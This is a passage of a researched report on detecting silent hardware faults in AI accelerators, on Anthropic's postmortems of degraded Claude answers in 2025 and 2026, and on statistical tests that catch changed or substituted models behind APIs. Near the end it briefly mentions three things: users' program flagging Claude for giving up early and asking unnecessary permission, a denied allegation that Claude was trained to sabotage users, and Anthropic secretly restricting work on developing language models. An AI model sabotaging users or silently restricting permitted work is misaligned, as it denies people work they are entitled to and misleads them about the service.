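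Ripple found some defects that the longer tests could not, because switching rapidly between tests and ordinary work triggered them. Dixit and colleagues also credit it with much lower total testing time. Their figures don't support this if Fleetscanner's 4 billion seconds of testing built up evenly over three years, which is about 110 million seconds a month. Ripple's advantage is instead that it reaches every machine sooner.

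By July 2025, Fleetscanner covered all of Meta's machines, both AI and non-AI, every 45 to 60 days, and Ripple covered them within days. If a fault appears at a random time and Fleetscanner is certain to catch it on the next pass, the fault goes undetected for three to four weeks on average. Meta considers this too slow for some faults.

### A self-test made of small networks

Yi He's 2023 University of Chicago dissertation, *Resilient Deep Learning Accelerators*, builds a test for AI accelerators out of small neural networks. Chip factories use programs to generate test patterns from a fault model, but they usually apply the patterns through scan chains, which many accelerators don't make available in service. The dissertation turns the same patterns into network inputs and weights, so the accelerator can run the test like any other network.

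The method depends on the accelerator's layout. Yi He used NVDLA, an inference accelerator whose design Nvidia has made public. It has 16 multiplying units, each of which multiplies 64 inputs by 64 weights and adds the products. These units contain no complicated memory of earlier steps, so a standard program can generate test patterns for them, each with 64 inputs and 64 weights. A one-layer network with those inputs and 16 copies of those weights sends the pattern to all 16 units at once. The test then reads the sums from an internal buffer and compares them with the correct ones.

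Testing for stuck-at faults this way takes 5,802 patterns and 5,802 tiny networks. A second set of patterns tests for transition faults, in which a gate reaches the right value too slowly. Detecting one requires two different patterns in succession, but NVDLA keeps each set of weights for 16 clock cycles, so the weights change in the 17th.

The next part of the chip, which adds up results from the multiplying units, can't receive its test patterns directly, so the method has to find inputs and weights whose products add up to each required number. It writes the number as a sum of powers of two and assigns one product to each power. To deliver 13, for example, three of the 64 products can be 8, 4 and 1, and the rest 0.

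The control circuits, which decide which input meets which weight, are harder to test because their behaviour depends on many earlier steps. Yi He tests only the control functions that the network in service needs, by running that network's own layers with specially chosen numbers. Suppose a unit should use the weights 4 and 5, but a fault makes it fetch 6 and 4. The inputs (1, 2) and (2, 4) don't reveal this:

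| Inputs | Sum with weights 4 and 5 | Sum with weights 6 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 14 | 14 |
| (2, 4) | 28 | 28 |
| (3, 1) | 17 | 22 |

The second input only doubles the first, so it adds no information. The inputs (1, 2) and (3, 1) are linearly independent (neither is a multiple of the other), and only the weights 4 and 5 give both correct sums. Similarly, n linearly independent inputs are enough to determine n weights. Inputs made of random positive numbers were linearly independent in all 100 trials on the largest layers of two networks.

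In simulation, the patterns for the computing units detected 99.8% of the stuck-at faults and 98.8% of the transition faults that a program could expose. For the control circuits, Yi He proves 100% coverage of faults that affect either the inputs or the weights, but not both. Random test programs covered less than 80% of the faults in the whole design.

The run times below are for the transition and control tests at 2.5 gigahertz. The stuck-at patterns add about 0.14 milliseconds. The storage figures include all the tests.

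| Network in service | Run time | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet B2 | 1.57 ms | 157 MB |
| GoogLeNet | 2.36 ms | 158 MB |
| YOLOv3 | 10.81 ms | 626 MB |
| DenseNet | 17.28 ms | 638 MB |

The tests are fast enough to run every minute, but they need a lot of storage for a small device. To finish in 17 milliseconds, the DenseNet test would have to handle its data at over 30 gigabytes per second. Flash storage is much slower, so the data would have to be in main memory already. The test also needs software access to the accelerator's internal buffers.

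The coverage figures also have a more basic limit, because they count modeled faults, which may not match real defects. Mitra and colleagues call stuck-at faults "grossly inaccurate" as a description of real defects. They cite an estimate that, for one large class of defects, over 90% of detections in factory tests happen by luck, because the faults that the patterns target can't explain them. A test with 99% coverage of a fault model may therefore catch a much smaller share of defective chips. Nobody has tried Yi He's test on a set of chips with real defects.

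Only about 56 megabytes of the test data are for the computing units. This part depends on the chip alone, so it stays valid when the operator installs another network. The rest, along with its reference responses, depends on the layers of the installed network, so an operator who replaces GoogLeNet with DenseNet must also replace most of the test.

### Replacing the tests on an Intel processor

Intel's In-Field Scan was designed to let operators replace tests on chips already in service, although it tests processor cores rather than AI accelerators. Its scan tests set and read the registers inside a core. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *In-Field Scan*, Intel publishes the tests as files, called images, with separate ones for each processor model and revision. The operator puts them in a fixed folder, and a driver loads one into a reserved area of memory.

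The driver first loads a list of hashes and then loads the test in pieces. According to Joseph's *platform/x86/intel/ifs*, the note that accompanies this part of the driver, the processor itself compares each piece with its hash. It copies the piece to secured memory if they match and reports a failure if they don't.

To run the test, the driver stops all work on one core for up to 200 milliseconds. It tests the cores one at a time, so a 64-core processor needs up to about 13 seconds per image. The result is "pass", "fail" or "untested". A test can time out or stop halfway, so a monitoring program that checks only for "fail" would count an unfinished test as a pass.

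An operator can replace a test with one command, which writes the number of another test image, such as 2, to a control file. The driver then loads that image. Linux kernel documentation also describes a file that shows the version of the loaded image, so an operator can check which machines still have an old one. A newer type of test reuses the factory's test suite. It isolates the core during the test and then returns it to its earlier state.

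Mitra and colleagues trace In-Field Scan to a research design called CASP, which stores compressed test patterns in off-chip flash so that engineers can replace them. In a published evaluation, CASP added 1% to the chip's area and power and slowed it by 3% when tests ran alongside normal work. Amazon's Deterministic In-Fleet Scan Test and NVIDIA's In-System Test use the same idea. NVIDIA's test dates from 2019, so a form of updatable scan test has existed for AI hardware since at least then. In the abstract of its conference talk *Silent Errors in Large-Scale LLM Training*, NVIDIA describes the faults' effect on training and inference as poorly understood.

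### New patterns for a newly found defect

Suppose engineers discover that some processors compute 3 × 4 as 10, and they write a test for this multiplication. Before running it on every machine, they need to show that it detects the defect on the processors where they found it. This can be difficult, as manufacturers couldn't reproduce the problem in 36% of the chips that Google returned. Another 18% led to a new test that works, and for 10% the manufacturer knew that its tests missed the defect but couldn't fix them.

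The new test must also pass on sound chips at every voltage and temperature they are meant to work at. Harsher conditions can make a sound chip fail, which would lead an operator to throw away good hardware. The expected result should come from a source other than the chips under test. Simulating the chip's design provides it, but simulation is so much slower than the chip that it suits only short tests.

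A test that runs alongside users' work must not disturb it. Meta tries new Ripple tests on a sample of machines running different kinds of work, and reduces the testing until the slowdown is below a set limit. It can then extend a test for a new defect to all its machines within a couple of weeks.

Defects can remain even when a test finds fewer and fewer of them. Mitra and colleagues report many cases in which detections declined, suggesting that few bad chips remained, until further tests exposed many more.

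### New reference responses after an update

A new model produces different outputs, so the operator has to record new reference responses. A new compiler may also require this, since it can change the order of additions.

The machine used to record a test's reference result may already be faulty. Suppose a test multiplies the inputs 3 and 2 by the weights 4 and 5 and adds the products. The correct sum is 22, but a processor that computes 3 × 4 as 10 gives 20. If the operator records 20 as the reference, the faulty machine will pass every later test. Sound machines will give 22 and fail, and the operator may remove them from service.

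Letting each machine record its own reference is worse, because then no machine fails. If one in 1,000 machines is defective, up to ten machines in a group of 10,000 could store a wrong response as correct, and the update would erase the only evidence that they are defective.

An operator can reduce this risk by running the old test again just before installing the update. If the responses still match, the faults that this test can detect were absent at that point. Hardware test patterns that don't depend on the model, such as those for NVDLA's multiplying units, provide a second check. After the update, the operator can record the new responses on several machines, accept them only if they agree, and send them to all the other machines as the reference. If one machine in 1,000 is defective, two machines chosen at random will both be defective about one time in a million, and even then a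 wrong reference would be accepted only if both made the same mistake.

Agreement between machines is only useful if they work independently. During training, many machines hold copies of the same model and combine their results at every step. Altenbernd and colleagues point out that comparing these copies can't reveal an error that has already spread to all of them. A compiler bug has the same effect, since every sound machine then produces the same wrong number. The new model and compiler therefore need a correctness check before anyone records their responses as the reference. Otherwise the reference will contain the mistake, and wrong output from sound chips will pass as normal.

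### New alarm thresholds

Google looks for defective processors with a rule that counts operating system crashes. In an example from Mitra and colleagues, the rule flags a core if, within 30 days, the machine crashes at least five times, at least 80% of the crashes are on that core, and they occur in at least three different functions. The last condition helps to exclude software bugs, which tend to crash the same function repeatedly.

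Google then tested the flagged cores thoroughly. Over 70% corrupted data, fewer than 10% showed no sign of it, and the tests were inconclusive for the rest. Engineers would want such results before changing the threshold for flagging a core. Lowering it from five crashes to three would probably catch some defective cores earlier, but Google would have to repeat the tests to find out how many of the new alarms were false.

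Validation needs records from machines with known defects and from sound machines over a period long enough to include all their usual work. Defective machines are scarce. AEGIS found only 13 faulty graphics processors in 35 million hours. Even if a new threshold caught all 13, it could miss up to about 21% of such processors, at 95% confidence.

Some thresholds also depend on the model. Yi He derives limits for values inside the training algorithm, such as its record of past gradients, and treats anything beyond them as a hardware fault. Altenbernd and colleagues object that gradients in language-model training vary widely and can be extreme without any fault, so a fixed limit is hard to justify. After a model update, normal values may cross the old limits and cause many alarms. Raising the limits until the alarms stop would also suppress alarms from any real faults. To set new limits, the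 operator needs measurements of the new model on hardware that has passed separate tests.

### Are periodic tests practical for AI accelerators?

Several groups argue that stored tests are a poor way to find faulty AI accelerators, though these groups tend to be proposing alternatives. The AEGIS paper says that existing offline tests and online detectors have either high overhead or low accuracy in language-model training. Its own program runs a lightweight check first and a thorough one only when something looks wrong, and it slowed training by 0.86%. Meta says that tests are limited to specific instructions and that Hardware Sentinel, its program for analysing software crashes and exceptions, outperforms them by 41%, but it does not say what the 41% measures.

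The objection about overhead is the weaker one. Meta runs both of its schemes on AI hardware, and a 17-millisecond test every minute would take up about 0.03% of an accelerator's time. The 17-millisecond figure comes from a simulation of a fairly simple inference chip. Testing is more difficult in a training cluster because pausing one accelerator holds up all the others, but the operator can test them all during the same pause.

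The objection about missed faults has better support, though the evidence comes from one type of server at Google, not from accelerators in particular. Tests before and after the servers went into service found only 41% of the defective machines. Signs such as crashes led to another 49%, and checks inside users' programs found the last 10%. Google counts each machine under the method that caught it first, so some machines in the other two groups might have failed a later test.

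The alternatives also miss faults or find them late. Mitra and colleagues suggest checking only a sample of the work, because a manufacturing defect is permanent and will cause errors again. But at the median error rate for Google's defective accelerators, checking 1% of the running time would take about 12 years on average to catch one wrong output. Mitra and colleagues also see little evidence that scan tests with better patterns and test conditions could not find the defective chips that today's tests miss. In the meantime, stored tests are most useful when the operator has another way to know where to look, such as Google's crash rule for processors.

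## The degraded Claude answers of August and September 2025

A language-model service can also fail when all its chips work. In August and early September 2025, some users of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, got worse answers than before. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes this to three faults in the software and settings used to run the models.

Anthropic offers Claude in several sizes, from Haiku (the smallest) through Sonnet to Opus. Customers reach the models through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI or Anthropic's own service. The models run on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's graphics processors and Google's TPUs. Anthropic wants the answers to be equally good on all three, so its engineers have to validate every change on every platform.

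| Fault | Models | Dates | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; fix deployed 4 September, complete by 18 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | 25–28 August | Not published |
| Corrupted output | Sonnet 4 | 25 August–2 September | Not published |
| Most probable token lost | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | From 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates); removed 4 September from Haiku 3.5 and 12 September from Opus 3 | Not published |

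### Requests on the wrong servers

A model's context window is the most text it can take into account at once. In August 2025, Anthropic was preparing servers for a window of a million tokens. From 5 August, a routing error sent some short Sonnet 4 requests to these servers instead of the ordinary ones. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, the distribution of work among servers, which unintentionally sent many more short requests to the million-token servers. The worst hour was on 31 August. The share of requests misrouted was far smaller on other platforms, peaking at 0.18% on Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

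About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. A low error rate can produce this figure because people send many messages. If each message had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 would have a 30% chance of at least one misrouted message. In practice the chances weren't independent, because follow-ups usually went to the same server as the earlier request. One user could therefore get a whole conversation of poor answers while a colleague noticed nothing.

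Anthropic doesn't explain why the long-context servers answered short requests worse. A common way to extend a context window is to rescale the numbers that mark each token's position, which can make a model slightly worse at handling short texts. It is unknown whether Anthropic's servers did this.

### Thai greetings in English answers

On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a wrong setting to the TPU servers behind its own API. A feature meant to speed up the servers then occasionally gave high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An answer to an English question could have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code could contain obvious syntax errors.

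In an early public notice, Anthropic reported a decline in the quality of Opus 4.1's answers from 17:30 UTC on 25 August to 02:00 on 28 August. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, the software developer Simon Willison put the duration at 56.5 hours and called the notice remarkable because complaints that a model has got worse often turn out to be unfounded. Anthropic attributed the decline to an update to the software that runs the models, which it had already withdrawn from Opus 4.1. The dates and models suggest that this was the same fault. If so, Sonnet 4 ran with it for five more days.

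### How the best candidate disappeared

A language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a separate program, the sampler, draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. Before drawing, the sampler discards improbable tokens by a method called top-p sampling. It keeps the most probable tokens, in order, until their combined probability reaches a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999 for Claude, and discards the rest.

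Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is", the threshold is 0.99, and only five tokens have any chance of coming next.

| Token | Model's probability | Chance of selection | Chance if the sampler loses "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 90% | 90.5% | 0% |
| the | 5% | 5.0% | 50% |
| a | 3% | 3.0% | 30% |
| located | 1.5% | 1.5% | 15% |
| Lyon | 0.5% | 0% | 5% |

Normally, the first four tokens add up to 99.5%, so the sampler discards "Lyon" and scales up the rest slightly. If "Paris" drops out before this step, the remaining four tokens share the whole probability, and the sampler picks "Lyon" one time in 20. The model calculates the probabilities correctly in both cases.

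The sampler has to sort tokens by probability to find the most probable ones. This is slow because the probabilities are spread among the tens of chips or more that each model occupies. Anthropic used a faster function called approximate top-k to find the k most probable tokens. It may get some of the least probable of those k wrong, which hardly matters. But XLA, the compiler that translates the sampler's code into instructions for the TPU, had a bug that sometimes made the function return completely wrong results, including lists without the most probable token.

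An earlier workaround had hidden this bug. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the TPU servers occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, where the sampler should always choose it. They installed the workaround and later traced the problem to rounding. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so different steps could rank different tokens highest. In a simplified case, the highest probability is 0.4004, which a 16-bit step rounds to about 0.40039. If the next step keeps only tokens with a probability of at least 0.4004, it discards the most probable token.

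The new sampling code of late August fixed the rounding problem, so the engineers removed the workaround. This exposed the compiler bug that the workaround had hidden. The bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. It also depended on the operations before and after it in the program and on whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

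Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5. For Opus 3, it relied on user reports that matched the symptoms. It couldn't reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the change there as a precaution. Its engineers then switched to an exact top-k function, which now had a much smaller performance penalty than they remembered, and moved some more steps to 32-bit numbers.

### Which checks could have caught the faults

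Anthropic doesn't go through the checks in the table below, so the verdicts are inferences from its description of the faults.

| Check | Wrong servers | Corrupted output | Lost token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | Only if the two kinds of server held different weights | No | No |
| Checksum on matrix products | No | Probably not | No |
| Stored internal record | Only if the test took the same route as users' requests | Only if the record included the final probabilities | Only if it included the sampler's choice, at an affected batch size |
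| Fixed prompts | If repeated often on the users' route | If repeated often | If repeated often under normal load |
| Evaluation | If run through the live service and precise enough | If precise enough | If precise enough, under normal load |

A checksum that verifies a chip's matrix multiplications would not have caught the sampler's error, because the sampler lost its token after the last multiplication. LM-Fix, which hashes a model's last layer, would have recorded the same hash as before for the same reason. Anthropic says the corrupted output also arose during token generation, but doesn't say at which step.

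In the routing fault, some requests went to the wrong kind of server. Both kinds could have passed their own tests, since the long-context servers presumably matched a long-context reference and nothing was wrong with the ordinary ones. A test could catch the fault only if it was routed like a user's request, and even then only one test in 125 would have been misrouted at first.

Some simpler checks might have worked better than any in the table. A program could have counted the short requests handled by long-context servers, which requires no judgement about the answers and could have revealed the routing error on 5 August. For the lost token, a program could have found the largest number in a list exactly and checked that the approximate function kept it. Like a checksum, this check could run on users' own requests. But the engineers would have had to leave it in place permanently, because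 the bug could vanish when the operations around it changed.

To catch corrupted output, Anthropic has added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. Running such a test on a fixed set of English prompts avoids the false alarms it would raise on live traffic, for example when someone asks for a translation into Thai. Generated code is even easier to check, because a parser can decide whether its syntax is valid. A syntax check is one of the few real test oracles for a language model's output, though it doesn't establish that the program does the right thing.

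InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a related criticism by Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News. He was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests, small programs that check one function against known results, and by Anthropic's plan to rely even more on evaluations. His criticism is fair for the lost token, because the right result can be computed. But a unit test would have caught that bug only if it used one of the affected batch sizes.

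### Why detection took weeks

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. It released the routing fix 30 days after the error first appeared.

Before a release, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also make spot checks and try the change on a small group first. These checks missed the decline, and Anthropic admits it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests can lower a benchmark score by at most 0.8 points, and random variation between runs easily hides a drop that small.

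Claude also often recovers from isolated mistakes. In the example above, a model that has lost "Paris" may write "the" and continue with "city of Paris". This helps the user, but a benchmark that marks only the final answer would count it as correct and miss the error.

The three faults overlapped in time and produced different symptoms at different rates on different hardware. Users' reports therefore contradicted one another, and the decline looked random. When complaints surged on 29 August, Anthropic's engineers didn't immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, which seemed routine.

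Privacy rules slowed the search further. Anthropic restricts its engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't examine the answers that people were complaining about. Most users would want to keep these rules despite this drawback. The rules also increase the value of checks that need no human reader, such as a count of misrouted requests.

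In response, Anthropic promised evaluations that distinguish working from broken implementations more reliably. It also said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers. This promise addresses the routing fault most directly, because a test that bypasses the router can't detect a routing error. Anthropic also promised tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy, and asked users to keep reporting problems.

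### Claude Code in spring 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic explained another decline in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026. It again gave three causes, but all were changes to products built around the models, mainly Claude Code, and the API was unaffected.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. The setting controls how long the model works on a problem, and at high effort the model sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results but much shorter waits. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and on 7 April Anthropic reversed the change.

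The second cause was a bug in code introduced on 26 March. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that the model can use it at later steps. The new code was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it cleared the reasoning at every later step and kept only the latest block, so Claude became forgetful and repeated itself. Anthropic believes the bug also used up customers' usage limits faster, because the service could no longer reuse its stored copy of the conversation. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

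On 16 April, Anthropic instructed the model to write at most 25 words between tool uses and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. It put the instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that accompanies every request. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. One evaluation in a later, broader set showed a 3% drop for two Opus models, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

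Only the clearing of reasoning was a malfunction like those of 2025. The other two changes worked exactly as the developers intended, so an integrity check would have treated them as approved updates. Finding the harm required judging quality. Tests of the models and their servers would have passed throughout, and so would the continuous evaluations promised in 2025 if they ran only through the API.

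The bug also shows the limits of Hearn's advice. It got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, tests of the whole program and Anthropic's own use of the product. It affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Finding the cause took more than a week. A test that left a session idle for that long, continued it and counted the blocks of reasoning could probably have caught the bug, but someone would have had to think of testing that sequence.

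Users noticed both declines first, and in 2026 some of them had measurements. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip maker AMD, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from studying code first to editing it first. Her team also built a program that flagged Claude for giving up early, dodging responsibility or asking for unnecessary permission. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports that the flags rose from zero in early March to about ten a day. The program was a concurrent test that needed no access to the model.

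Anthropic's new promises concern the product. It will have more of its staff use the same version of Claude Code as customers, run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to the system prompt, and gradually release changes that might reduce quality.

### What users doubted

Many users suspected in 2025 that Anthropic was lowering Claude's quality to save computing power. *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), a developer's blog post of 9 September, points out that the decline overlapped with new usage limits on 28 August. The developer demanded the change logs, the routing percentages and the exact rollout times. Eight days later, Anthropic published many of these dates and the percentages for the routing fault, but no percentages for the other two faults. It stated that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or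 server load.

The published faults fit the symptoms, and Anthropic described the lost token in enough detail for engineers to assess its account. But outsiders can't check the company's routing records, and they can't rule out a fourth cause just because three faults were real. Two of the faults arose by accident from efforts to save computing time. The corrupted output came from a feature meant to make the models run faster, and the lost token came from a function chosen for speed. None of the faults shows that Anthropic decided to give users worse answers.

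Some users also had reason to doubt that the problems were over. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public incident page, listed the routing fault as resolved on 9 September, but according to the later report, the fix didn't reach all of Anthropic's own platform until 16 September, or Bedrock until 18 September. On 12 September, Anthropic added Opus 3 to the list of models affected by a fault it had also listed as resolved.

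The suspicions returned in 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, describes users who felt that the company had first blamed them and suspected a shortage of computing power. Anthropic acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure but attributed the decline to the documented causes. In Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), it denied that the change in effort was related to computing constraints. Whatever the motive, users were right that the company had chosen to make Claude Code think less, and Anthropic knew that the change slightly lowered quality.

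The earliest change in the April report dates from 4 March, but Laurenzo's analysis put much of the fall in reasoning before the end of February. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied to her on Hacker News (as bcherny) that a February update had hidden the reasoning from stored transcripts without reducing it, which could distort her measurements. He also mentioned a change on 9 February that let the model decide how long to think. The April report doesn't discuss that change. A commenter in the same thread, who claimed to have written the analysis, made the unproven allegation that Anthropic varied the amount of reasoning with server load.

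Nolan cites tests by the security company Veracode in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. A one-point difference between two models is weak evidence of a sudden decline. Axios suggests that users may simply have got used to Claude and begun to notice its flaws. This may explain some complaints, but not the ones that match a documented fault.

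A later admission gives the doubts more weight. According to *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, Anthropic restricted some requests without warning users during the first two days of its Fable 5 model in June 2026. The restrictions applied to work on developing advanced language models, so a test with prompts on other subjects would have found nothing unusual. Anthropic called the secrecy a mistake, ended it on 10 June and said about 0.03% of traffic was affected. Anthropic has therefore altered Claude's answers without telling users, though its reason had nothing to do with demand, and this doesn't show that the declines of 2025 or early 2026 were intentional.

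## Output tests for language-model services and a proposed list of faults

Customers who suspect that a language-model service has changed usually can't inspect its weights, activations or routing records, so they can only send prompts and read the answers. A difference between one old answer and one new answer proves little, because random sampling rarely produces the same text twice. Output tests therefore compare large samples of answers.

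### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed a statistical test of whether two sets of answers come from the same model. In their main set-up, the tester sends 25 prompts, each asking for the continuation of a Wikipedia passage. The tester collects 250 answers from the service, ten per prompt, and another 250 from a reference, such as a copy of the published weights or the same service at an earlier date.

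The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they match. The test then computes

D = (mean similarity within the reference) + (mean similarity within the service) − 2 · (mean similarity between the two)

If both sets come from the same model, D should be close to 0. Suppose the reference set is "red apple" and "red pear", and the service's set is "green pear" and "green plum". If similarity is the number of matching words, it is 1 within each set. Only one of the four pairs between the sets has a match ("pear"), so the mean similarity between the sets is 0.25 and D is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 1.5.

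To find out whether 1.5 is unusually large, the tester shuffles the answers between the two sets and computes D again. These four answers can form two pairs in only three ways, which give D values of 1.5, 0 and −1.5. A value as high as 1.5 comes up one time in three by chance, so four answers are far too few. With hundreds of answers, there are enough ways to shuffle them for the tester to recognise a coincidence.

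In simulations with a 5% false alarm rate, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting an altered model, such as one with compressed weights or a hidden watermark in its text. It was much less likely to detect a change that was only between 32-bit and 16-bit weights. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each one provider's version of one of four Llama models published by Meta. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's weights at both precisions. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Every endpoint of Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed. He and his co-authors disclose this interest and state that no provider saw the results before publication.

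The providers have since had two years to change their software and models, so the count of 11 describes the services only as they were then. D was only moderately correlated with differences in accuracy on a set of programming tasks, so the count did not establish that 11 services were bad. Like any integrity check, the test can flag a harmless change or even an improvement.

### Cheaper tests from 2025 and 2026

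Some services return the logarithms of the model's probabilities for the most likely next tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use these numbers instead of whole answers. Their test sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token. The log probabilities vary a little between requests, partly because of batching, so the test averages them for each token over several requests and compares the averages from two periods. If one token's average moves from −0.5 to −0.6 and another's from −2.0 to −2.3, the mean absolute difference is (0.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.2. Repeatedly shuffling the requests between the two periods and recomputing the difference indicates whether 0.2 is larger than chance would produce.

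The test had an AUROC of 0.915 on 290 altered copies of five small models, compared with 0.670 for Model Equality Testing and 0.878 for a set of 100 algebra questions. At GPT-4.1 prices, collecting one sample an hour for a year would cost $0.14 with the new test, $146 with Model Equality Testing and $332 with the algebra questions.

Over more than four months, the team monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers and found 37 suspected changes. Two of the providers they contacted didn't reply and two others declined to give details, so the causes remain unknown. To avoid false alarms, the team reported a change only if the mean difference was above 1.0, equivalent to probabilities changing by a factor of about 2.7. With that threshold, they would probably have missed the smallest changes that the test detected in the laboratory, such as a single step of extra training.

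The method also depends on the provider's cooperation. Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a marketplace for language-model services, returned log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for its GPT-4.1 models there, which blocked one-token probes. If a service reports probabilities from before sampling, the test can't detect a fault in the sampler, such as the one that dropped Claude's most probable token.

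A test described by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, needs only the text. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place, the counterpart of pictures near a decision boundary. If the scores of two tokens differ by Δ, the ratio of their probabilities is

e^(Δ/T)

where T is the temperature, the setting that controls how strongly the sampler favours the most probable token. With a perfect tie, each token comes up half the time at any temperature above zero. Suppose a small change in the weights makes Δ 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the ratio is 1.01, and nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it is about 22,000, so a service that used to alternate between two answers now always gives the same one.

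To find such prompts, the tester sends random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most commercial services. Chauvin and colleagues tried the method on 131 endpoints and put its cost at one-thirtieth that of the next cheapest text-only test.

### How many probes a test needs

These tests work best when a fault affects every request. If it affects a small share, most of the probes get normal answers and the averages hardly move. For a fault that is obvious from a single answer, the tester needs to meet it only once. If it affects a share p of requests independently, the chance that n probes meet it at least once is

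1 − (1 − p)^n

If a fault affects 1% of requests, 299 probes have a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests, the share that Claude's routing error affected at first, takes 373 probes for the same chance, and one that affects 0.1% takes 2,995.

Many faults aren't obvious from a single answer, because a sound model also makes mistakes. The tester then has to compare two rates of correct answers, p₁ and p₂, and each sample needs about

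n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

questions. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To tell 88% accuracy from 90%, n is 7.84 × (0.1056 + 0.09) / 0.0004, or about 3,800 questions before the change and another 3,800 after it.

The two calculations can give very different sample sizes for the same fault. Suppose a fault turns 1% of answers into nonsense. If the tester recognises nonsense on sight, 299 probes are enough, but if the tester only marks answers as right or wrong, accuracy falls from 90% to 89.1%, and detecting that takes about 18,000 questions in each sample. Asking the same questions before and after greatly reduces the number needed, because hard questions no longer add noise. If 3% of the answers change from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right, about 780 questions are enough to detect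 the two-point drop in accuracy.

Sending more probes doesn't help if they all go to the same server. Suppose a service has 100 servers, one of them broken, and the router sends all requests from one account to the same server. The fault affects 1% of all requests, but a tester who sends 299 probes from one account has only a 1% chance of reaching the broken server, instead of the 95% chance they would have if the router chose a server at random for each probe. The chance depends on how many times the router chooses a server. If it chooses once per conversation, 30 conversations of ten probes each have only a 26% chance of reaching the broken server. This problem is realistic, because Claude's follow-up requests usually went to the same server as the previous request.

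### Tests for occasional substitution

Much of the work in 2026 concerns resellers that may secretly send some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that runs each returned answer through a copy of the advertised model and computes the answer's surprise, which is the sum of the negative logarithms of its token probabilities. The test counts answers whose surprise is more than 3 standard deviations above the average expected for the model's own answers to such a prompt. If that average is 60 and the standard deviation is 5, an answer with a surprise of 78 is 3.6 standard deviations above the average and is counted.

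Honest providers use different temperatures and other settings, which can make all the answers a little more or less surprising. To allow for this, the test first chooses the temperature at which the whole batch looks most typical. It also sets its alarm threshold from answers generated under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. On 26 apparently honest endpoints, its highest false alarm rate was 6.9%.

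When a reseller substitutes 10% of the answers, a batch of 200 contains about 20 substituted answers on average and almost certainly contains at least one. Yet the test raised an alarm in only 33% of simulated audits in the hardest of the four main settings, compared with 100% in the easiest. Answers from two closely related models can be too similar to tell apart, so the test can miss substitutions that are present in the batch. In the same experiments, an adapted version of Model Equality Testing never detected 10% substitution. However, TokenRhythm made the adaptation itself, and the original test was not designed to detect occasional changes.

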